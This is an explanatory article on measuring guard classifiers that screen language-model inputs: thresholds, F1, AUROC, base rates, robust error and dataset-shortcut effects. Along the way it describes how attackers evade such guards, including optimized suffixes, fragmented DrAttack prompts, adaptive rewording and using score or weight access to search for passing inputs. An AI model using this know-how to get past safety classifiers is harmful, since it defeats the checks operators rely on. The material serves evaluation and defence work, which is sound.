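# Held-out accuracy, F1 and resistance to evasion in classifiers that screen language-model inputs

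## What an input classifier decides and what its test score measures

Companies that offer large language models to the public often place a second, usually much smaller model called the guard in front of them. The guard reads each incoming text and decides whether the main model, the guarded model, should answer it. Developers tend to grade a guard as they would a spam filter, by collecting labelled examples, keeping some out of training, and counting the guard's mistakes on those. This count estimates how often the guard fails on inputs like the ones its developers gathered. An attacker, however, needs only one input that the guard gets wrong, and can search for it.

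### What a guard screens for

An input classifier's simplest target is a harmful request, which openly asks for something the guarded model's rules forbid. A jailbreak asks for the same thing in a form meant to get the model to answer anyway. Prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read for its user. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for injections by giving the classifier a software tool's output and asking whether that output contains an instruction that tries to change the assistant's behavior.

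The line between attack and benign input is a matter of policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four classes, ranging from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The company means to block the class that includes penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission, because a criminal could make the same request. A classifier's errors are therefore disagreements with labels that someone chose, and two developers could label the same request differently.

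Systems also differ in how they handle a flagged request. Some refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field.

### How developers build one

The smallest guards are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a continuation, and a small layer on top converts those numbers into a score. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one example, and its larger version has about 279 million parameters, a few percent of the size of the next kind of guard.

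Another kind of input classifier is a generative language model that developers have fine-tuned to write a verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one. The researchers wrote rules for permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate example requests from the rules, and created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these requests and applying known jailbreak techniques. They then wrapped each input in a template that explains the task and trained the classifier to predict the verdict as the next word. Many public guards follow the same broad pattern. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them, with one to nine billion parameters. Two of the ten answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict in 13.6% and 11.1% of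 their responses, a fault that an encoder cannot have.

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge the input instead of training a classifier, but running a comparably capable model on every request can double the bill.

A probe is a very small classifier that adds little cost because its input is the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes while processing a prompt. It can still stop the answer before it begins. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade used the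 language model for less than 10% of inputs and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Google has since put probes of this kind into production.

Some classifiers read more than the input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's input classifier with one that also reads the reply as the model writes it, because attackers had learned to split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces across a long prompt. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have the model assess the conversation after it has replied. A guard that reads only the input lacks this extra evidence, so these systems' results do not carry over to it.

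### From text to decision

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a sentence telling the model to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each. A linear probe multiplies each vector by learned weights, averages the results over all the tokens and adds a constant. If this gives 1.4, the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts it to a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

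The score is not yet a decision. For that the guard needs a threshold τ:

flag the input if score > τ, otherwise let it through.

The guard flags the email when the cut-off τ is 0.5 but passes it, with the same score, when τ is 0.9. Some systems use more than one cut-off. In the vendor policy that Li and colleagues tested, a score of 0.35 on a hazard question sends an input to human review, and a score of 0.70 blocks it.

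Developers choose the threshold after training, in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on a validation set, weighting some kinds of false alarm most heavily. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead gave priority to avoiding misses. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

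A threshold that suits one stream of inputs may not suit another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports mostly favorable results for probes, but also reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Counting the mistakes

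Once the threshold is fixed, every labelled input lands in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Take an invented guard and a held-out test set of 500 attacks and 500 benign inputs:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 475 true positives (TP) | 25 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Benign input | 5 false positives (FP) | 495 true negatives (TN) | 500 |

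The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Example guard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 475/500 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5/500 = 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 475/480 = 99% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 970/1,000 = 97% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.97 |

Recall and the false-positive rate together describe the guard's operating point, and neither means much alone. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a comparison of encoder guards, reports that one published classifier caught every attack in the test set (perfect recall) but also flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts.

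Accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs passed, weighted by how common each class is in the test set (*What the F-measure doesn't measure*, 2015). Guards that behave very differently can therefore have the same accuracy. Young measured accuracies of 60.7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 59.9% for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, but the NVIDIA guard passed 90% of benign prompts and caught 45% of harmful ones, while the Meta guard passed 64% and caught 58%. The better choice depends on whether a developer is more concerned about missing harmful prompts or annoying users by blocking benign ones.

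F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. In counts, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It does not include true negatives, and it changes with the share of attacks in the test set, which matters a lot when real attacks are rare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as τ moves from one end of its range to the other, and the area beneath it has a simple reading:

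AUROC = P(score of a random attack > score of a random benign input), with ties counted as half.

An AUROC of 0.5 is what random scores would give, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every benign input. The example guard's four counts only narrow its AUROC to a range. Each of the 475 flagged attacks must score higher than each of the 495 passed benign inputs, and each of the 5 flagged benign inputs must score higher than each of the 25 missed attacks. The order of the remaining pairs, out of 250,000, is unknown, so the AUROC is between 0.9405 and 0.9995.

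AUROC measures how well a guard ranks attacks above benign inputs, so a guard with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks at a given threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for Prompt Guard 2 before any further training, against 0.85 for PIGuard. At their default thresholds, however, Prompt Guard 2 caught 13.6% of the attacks and PIGuard caught 35.6%. Prompt Guard 2's threshold was so strict that it flagged fewer than one benign input in a thousand, but it also missed most attacks.

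### Held-out error and robust error

All of these measures are averages over a sample. Write D for the source of the labelled inputs, x for an input, y for its true label and f(x) for the guard's decision. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

held-out error = E[1(f(x) ≠ y)],

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D. The example guard's held-out error is 3%, from 25 misses and 5 false alarms in 1,000 inputs. That figure is an estimate, and so are its parts. Five false alarms among 500 benign inputs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. A larger sample from D would narrow the range.

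An attacker does not draw from D. Let A(x) be the set of alterations of x that are open to the attacker and that leave the true label unchanged, so that an altered attack still serves its purpose. Then

robust error = E[max over x′ in A(x) of 1(f(x′) ≠ y)].

For each input, the maximum is 1 if at least one allowed alteration makes the guard err. Researchers who study image classifiers use the same definition, often with small pixel changes as A(x).

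Robust error is never lower than held-out error as long as A(x) includes x itself, meaning that the attacker may leave the input unchanged. For each input, the maximum error over A(x) is then at least as large as the error at x, so the same is true of the averages.

A classifier can have zero held-out error and still be vulnerable to evasion. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every input that the test distribution D can produce, and a certain phrase never occurs in those inputs. Its held-out error is zero no matter how it treats that phrase. If it passes every input that contains the phrase, and an attacker can add the phrase to any attack without spoiling the attack, then every attack has a version that gets through. More test data from D would not reveal the problem, because the phrase would not be in that data either.

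If attackers alter only attacks and benign inputs stay unchanged, the example guard's robust error lies between 3%, if no alteration ever helps, and 50.5%, if every attack has an alteration that works (500 misses and the same 5 false alarms). The upper figure is this low only because half of the test set is benign. For attacks alone, the range is 5% to 100%, and an F1 of 0.97 is consistent with any value in that range.

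One probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that an adaptive attack had reworked. The reworked prompts scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain ones. The highest score among them was −10.5, well below the blocking threshold of −5.2, so a slightly misplaced threshold does not explain the failure.

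### What the attacker can see

Robust error counts the evasions that exist, but whether a particular attacker finds one depends partly on what information the guard exposes. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge, usually labeled black-box, gray-box or white-box. For a guard, it is more useful to ask what the attacker can learn from it.

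An attacker with label-only access can submit an input and learn only whether the guard flagged it. Most users of a deployed system have at least this access. Anthropic, for example, notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5. Each attempt yields one bit of information, so a blocked attempt doesn't show how close the input came to passing.

An attacker who can see the guard's scores can tell that a rewording helped even if the guard still blocks it, for example when the score falls from 0.97 to 0.91. An attacker who has the weights can also run a private copy of the guard, calculate which changes to the text would lower the score fastest, and make thousands of attempts that the operator never sees. Anyone can download the ten guards that Young tested, so a company that deploys one of them unmodified should assume that its attackers have the weights too.

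An attacker can know a guard's design without having access to its scores or weights. Li and colleagues assume by default, as the realistic case, that the attacker knows the questions put to the classifier because the vendor has published them. Their strongest attacker buys access to the same commercial product, at about four cents per million input tokens, and refines attacks against it before trying the real target. Keeping scores and weights secret makes the search for evasions slower and more expensive, but every evasion remains in A(x). A tester who searches using only labels and finds none has therefore established only a lower bound on the robust error.

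## How the threshold and the share of attacks shape F1 and recall

The example guard had an F1 of 0.97 on a test set in which half of the inputs were attacks. Most chatbot users are not attackers, so attacks make up a much smaller share of the inputs in deployment. The guard's F1 can therefore fall sharply even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

### The same guard with fewer attacks

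Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign inputs. The guard still catches 95% of the attacks, for 950 correct flags, and still flags 1% of the benign inputs, for 9,990 false alarms. Its precision falls from 99% to 8.7% (950/10,940), and its F1 is 0.16.

The same calculation works for any mix. Write π for the share of attacks, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

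precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π).

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how the guard treats each kind of input, but π depends on whoever assembled the test set. Accuracy also depends on π, but here it moves the other way, rising from 97% to 99%, because nearly all the inputs are now benign and the guard passes nearly all of those. A guard that never flagged anything would reach 99.9% accuracy.

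Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true of the example guard. If it caught every attack instead of 95%, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If its false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1% instead, its precision would rise to 49%.

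*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calculates precision at different shares of attacks for a real prompt-injection guard, a fine-tuned encoder with an F1 of 0.988 on held-out examples. Its precision would be 89.3% with one attack in ten inputs, 43.1% with one in 100 and 7.0% with one in 1,000. These figures assume that the benign traffic resembles the ordinary prompts in the test set, of which the guard flagged about 1%. It flagged 31% of the benign prompts that Shire and Kim selected from public collections for touching on security, system prompts or similar topics. Precision would therefore be lower in a product whose users often ask about these topics.

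The share of attacks can change which of two thresholds gives the higher F1. For instance, a stricter threshold might cut the example guard's recall from 95% to 70% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05%.

| Share of attacks | Precision, original threshold | F1, original threshold | Precision, stricter threshold | F1, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
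| 10% | 91% | 0.93 | 99% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 | 93% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.16 | 58% | 0.64 |

A developer who picks the threshold with the best F1 on a balanced validation set is therefore optimizing it for traffic in which half the inputs are attacks. Shire and Kim chose thresholds this way for the guards they trained. Five training runs of the same encoder, differing only in random seed, produced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904, yet the five guards had almost the same F1. F1 was nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, so it was little help in choosing among them.

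F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, so it does not show which threshold is better in deployment, either. In the million inputs above, the stricter threshold produces about 9,500 fewer false alarms but misses 250 more attacks, a trade that only some developers would accept.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 leaves out true negatives because it combines precision, which is calculated only from flagged inputs, with recall, which is calculated only from attacks. As *What the F-measure doesn't measure* points out, the number of true negatives can therefore change arbitrarily without changing F1. If the example guard's developers added 100,000 benign inputs to the test set and the guard passed them all, its measured false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.005%, but its F1 would still be 0.97.

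A guard can wrongly flag many benign inputs and still have a respectable F1. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns of this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. A real case appears in *SALLIE*, by Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), which compares several detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections. One of them, PIShield, flagged all 600 benign texts in the test set, yet its F1 on text was 0.75. Because the set also contained 913 attacks, a rule that flagged every input would also have had an F1 of 0.75.

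A classifier that flags every input has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of attacks in the test set. This is 0.67 on a balanced test set and higher when attacks are in the majority. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign inputs passed, is 0.5 for this classifier whatever the share of attacks. PIShield's balanced accuracy on text is also about 0.5.

### Setting a threshold from benign inputs

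Developers who worry about false alarms often fix the rate in advance. They choose a false-positive budget α, such as 5% or 1%, and collect a calibration set C of benign inputs. They score each of these with the guard and put the threshold where only a share α of them score higher:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C.

With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, ten prompts score above τ. The rule uses no attacks, so the tester's choice of attacks does not affect the threshold. The rule also sets no target for recall, which depends on where the threshold falls.

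*PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, at its default threshold and found a recall of 22.8% with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. According to the paper, probably no model provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A target that low requires a large calibration set, because a guard with a true false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the target, would still flag none of 200 benign prompts about 13% of the time.

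"Calibration" also has a second meaning. A classifier's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are attacks. Shire and Kim roughly halved their guards' calibration error by rescaling the scores. The guards still flagged exactly as many harmless security-related prompts as before, because rescaling kept the scores in the same order and these prompts stayed on the same side of the threshold.

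### Budgets that do not carry over to real users

A threshold keeps false positives within the chosen limit only if the benign inputs in service resemble those in the calibration set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well this holds for four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal computations and a baseline that measures perplexity (how improbable the text is according to a language model). They ran all five with four open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of published jailbreaks, including computer-optimized suffixes, translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and jailbreaks that people had shared online.

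Much of the study concerns MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations at each layer of the model with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. It flags prompts whose pattern across the layers looks unusual. Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% depending on the model.

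The gap arose because the Dolly prompts used for calibration were easier to tell from attacks than what people actually type. Chance does not explain it. With 200 calibration prompts, bad luck could plausibly push the rate to about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. The small size of the calibration set does not explain it either, because equally small samples of ToxicChat gave thresholds that kept the rate closer to the budget. The rate also exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations on WildChat, a second collection of prompts from real users.

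Much of MTK's recall also depended on the threshold that produced the false alarms. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of the attacks on Llama-2 across the twelve families. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on ToxicChat, it caught 57.0%. A paper that reported 96.5% recall beside a nominal 5% false-positive rate would describe performance that the detector does not achieve on real users' prompts.

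Other studies have found larger failures. Azov and colleagues set most of their thresholds to allow no more than 0.1% false positives on validation data. On the test texts, one version of their own detector flagged 0.5% of benign inputs and another flagged 6%. A competing detector flagged 32%, and PIShield flagged all of them. Nearly all the benign validation texts were questions from an exam benchmark, while the test texts included hotel reviews and general instructions.

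*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks the replies of AI agents instead of their inputs, and its threshold led to both false alarms and missed problems. The guardrail raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models, but it flagged 7.8% of one model's new harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. The request templates and the document formats both changed between calibration and test, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

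Detectors that read activations can also drift when the guarded model is updated, because the update changes their inputs even if users behave as before. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe's old threshold as damaged if the update at least doubles or at least halves the false-positive rate. The second kind of damage is easier to overlook because missed attacks don't prompt complaints the way false alarms do.

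### High AUROC with low recall

Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to roughly 5%, but it left some families of attack almost undetected. One of them, SAA, puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds an optimized suffix. On Llama-2, MTK's recall for this family was only 11.4%, despite a high AUROC of 0.942. On Llama-3, its recall was 0.2% and its AUROC was 0.918.

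If every attack in a family gets the same score, AUROC is the share of benign inputs that score lower. If AUROC is 0.942, the other 5.8% of benign inputs score higher than the attacks. Any threshold with a false-positive rate below 5.8% misses the whole family, and any threshold with a higher rate catches all of it.

The SAA prompts on Llama-2 came close to this extreme. Recall was 11.4% when the false-positive rate on the test prompts was 5.4%, and 100% when it was 7.6%. In a test set of 500 benign prompts, the difference between those two false-positive rates is eleven false alarms.

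A guard that catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of α can still have an AUROC as high as 1 − α. For example, a guard with an AUROC of 0.99 can have a recall of zero at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, which could have skewed the results, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.2% of them with the suffix and 93.5% without it, so the suffix kept MTK from flagging most of the requests.

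Tightening the budget from 5% to 1% lowered recall much further. These are the results for Llama-3, averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Perplexity baseline | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

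MTK has the highest AUROC in the table, but when false alarms are limited to 1%, it catches less than half as many attacks as the linear probe. The probe's average of 41.6% is the highest that any of the four internal detectors reached on any of the four models at that limit. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors by these numbers, because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models. A 1% rate is only five false alarms among the 500 benign test prompts, so the actual rates vary somewhat.

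The averages hide large differences between attack families. At the 1% budget, MTK caught no SAA prompts on either Llama model, while the perplexity baseline, the crudest method in the study, caught all of them. The optimized suffixes look like gibberish, which has high perplexity. The baseline did much worse on fluent attacks.

Recall can also be low because a detector scores attacks below benign prompts. HiddenDetect usually did this for SAA on Llama-3, where its AUROC was 0.09. No threshold would make it useful against SAA there, whereas MTK on Llama-2 needed only a slightly larger budget.

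Changing the reference prompts helped in some cases but lowered recall on other attacks. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks and reset the threshold, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who patches a guard against one attack and tests it only on that attack would not notice the losses on other families.

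The attackers in this study submitted published jailbreaks, had no access to the detectors and did not try again after a failure. An attacker who can adapt could use the same prompts and also look for better ones, so the recall figures are a best case for the defender.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the attacks

Developers can lower the threshold to catch a family of attacks that their guard misses, but this works only if few benign inputs score as high as those attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors at the 99th percentile of benign scores and kept them fixed while the type of attack changed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, and the missed ones had average scores of 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. These low scores don't by themselves rule out a lower threshold, because most benign inputs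 may score even lower.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, report a case in which lowering the threshold appeared to fix a guard's failure on one family of attacks. The guard is a small encoder with a conventional classifier on top. Its F1 on held-out prompts was 0.955 at the default threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, the guard caught all 60 attacks with optimized suffixes and all 100 with encoded text, but none of the 60 from a family called DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and rebuilds it inside a harmless-looking template. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 60 DrAttack prompts.

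The researchers found the value 0.03 by trying a series of thresholds on those same 60 prompts. Recall was 75% at 0.04, 33% at 0.06 and zero at 0.07. If the benign scores are as low as the paper reports, these 60 attacks score above nearly all benign prompts, and a usable threshold exists. However, the result does not estimate how many new DrAttack prompts the guard would catch, because the researchers chose the threshold and measured recall on the same prompts. Recall is so sensitive to the threshold that a slightly different batch of attacks could score below 0.03 and be missed. To get an estimate, the researchers would have had to choose the threshold on some attacks and measure recall on others, preferably from a family not used to choose it.

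They could also have set the threshold using benign prompts alone. According to the paper, 99% of the 2,000 benign test prompts scored below 0.0087. Allowing a 1% false-positive rate would have put the threshold at 0.0087 and caught all 60 attacks. This would be much better evidence, because the threshold would have been chosen without looking at the attacks.

The paper's results for benign prompts are inconsistent. It reports that none of the 2,000 prompts scored above 0.027, so the lower threshold causes no false alarms. But it also reports a precision of 95.2% at the default threshold of 0.25, which implies that roughly one benign prompt in twenty scored above 0.25. These results cannot both be true of the same prompts, and without knowing which is right, readers cannot tell how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause.

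Ahmed and colleagues also suggest a variable threshold, which would drop to 0.03 whenever a prompt shows the framing typical of DrAttack. This would limit false alarms, but the attacker writes the framing and can change it. Shire and Kim warn that tying the threshold to features the attacker controls may let attackers evade the guard.

### Missing false-positive rates

Readers often can't check this because papers leave out the necessary numbers. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses against retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents for a language model to find and use in its answers. Twelve gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the defense used, and only one gave a measure of ranking such as AUROC. These defenses screen retrieved documents, and many of the planted documents contain false claims instead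 of instructions, so the counts may not carry over exactly to guards against jailbreaks.

Their own experiments show that a filter can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at its threshold. They trained a filter that caught every planted document in a medical collection. When they padded the planted documents with shuffled words to make them as long as the genuine ones, the filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted documents.

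Setting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. Many of the earlier misses were therefore due to the threshold, and a new one could correct them at a known false-positive rate. The remaining misses were planted documents that scored no higher than many genuine ones.

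## How shared data sources inflate held-out scores

Although AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it still depends on where the test inputs came from. Developers usually pool several public datasets and hold out a random subset of the examples for testing. The held-out examples then come from the same sources as the training examples, so a guard can score well on them by learning quirks of those sources that have nothing to do with attacks.

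### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs in total, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left six with only attacks, five with only benign text and six with both.

One of the all-attack datasets consists of emails with planted instructions, each laid out as a subject and a body. One of the benign datasets consists of emails from Enron, the energy company. A classifier could separate the two by layout or vocabulary without learning to recognize planted instructions. A random split puts emails of both kinds in the training and test sets, so the same differences also separate the held-out emails.

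Based on the dataset sizes that Fomin lists, a rule that knew only which dataset an input came from, and always answered with that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. The source is also easy to recognize. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset from a language model's activations, and it was right for 89.1% of inputs, compared with about 6% for guessing.

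The same thing can happen within a single dataset. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports that adding 24 attacks that encode or split the malicious text to the training data raised accuracy on attacks of these kinds built from other templates from 80.6% to 97.6%. No benign prompt in the training data was encoded or split, and the paper concludes that the classifier came to associate these forms themselves with attacks. The gain therefore may not reflect generalization, and the classifier may flag a programmer who pastes in harmless encoded text.

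Guards that follow written instructions can have this problem too. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), researchers trained a model to classify harmful requests and then changed the question to "is the user French?" The model kept answering yes to the kinds of harmful requests it had seen in training, even though it would have answered the new question correctly before that training.

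### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes away the advantage of a familiar source. It works like this:

1. Set one dataset, Dᵢ, aside completely.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on Dᵢ. If Dᵢ contains only attacks, the accuracy is the recall. If Dᵢ is all benign, the accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate.
4. Put Dᵢ back, set the next dataset aside and train a new classifier from scratch, until every dataset has had its turn.
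5. Report the results for each dataset, and pool the scores from all the rounds to get one AUROC.

Fomin compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the data together, splits it into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four language models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
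|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the two rounded scores for the smallest model are 16.9 points apart. Cross-validation also hid the differences between the models. The four cross-validation scores are within 0.003 of each other, while the scores with a dataset left out differ by up to 0.091. Some of the datasets provide official test splits, but these were no stricter than cross-validation, and Llama's AUROC on them was 0.997.

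The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. With Llama, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on one mixed collection of jailbreaks and injections and by 1.2 points on another. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Recall on a set of injections hidden in tool outputs was 98.9% with Llama and zero with the smallest Qwen model.

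The pooled AUROC may overstate the problem somewhat. It compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it drops when one probe's scores run higher than another's, even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. A mixed dataset avoids this because a single probe scores both its attacks and its benign inputs. AUROC on the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so at least some of the failures come from poor ranking within a dataset.

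Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap either. Fomin repeated the comparison using only mixed datasets, excluding one that is 95% malicious, and accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the test dataset was left out of training.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also inflate scores. About a tenth of the texts in Fomin's collection have an exact duplicate in another dataset, and all of these are benign, so the probes were tested on some benign inputs that were also in their training data. Similar datasets also raise scores. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, recall on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of jailbreak at a time, and the classifier's performance dropped most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others.

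### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes had picked up, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once, and many of them have a meaning that people can recognize. A linear classifier trained on the features gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ. Write wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ for the coefficient after retraining without dataset Dᵢ. The feature's retention is

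rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out. A retention near zero means its importance came from a single dataset, and a negative value means leaving out some dataset reversed its effect. One feature was much more active on attacks than on benign inputs, yet it kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out one dataset.

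Fomin called a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, on Llama 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, and on Gemma 22 of 50 (44%) were. The cut-off is arbitrary, and on Llama the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

Deleting all 14 of these shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

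Seven attempts to close the gap also failed. Their effects on accuracy with a dataset left out ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7:

- Training the classifier against an opponent that tries to name the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results were unstable.
- Three ways of giving some datasets or attack categories more weight each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points.
- Balancing attacks and benign inputs made almost no difference.
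- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma gained 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify the dataset lost 1.75 points.

The last attempt raised recall by 21.4 points on the emails with planted instructions but lowered it by 34.4 points on the injections in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing overall. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete one set and keep the other. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, and a better one may exist.

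### Released guards on newly written prompts

Outsiders rarely have a released guard's training data, so they can rarely retrain it with one dataset left out, but they can test it on new prompts. Young tested the ten released guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which give a harmful request a business or research pretext. The paper tabulates both accuracies for nine of the guards. The recall columns below are calculated from those accuracies and don't appear in the paper. They show ranges because Young doesn't report separate results for the ten benign prompts among the new ones.

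| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
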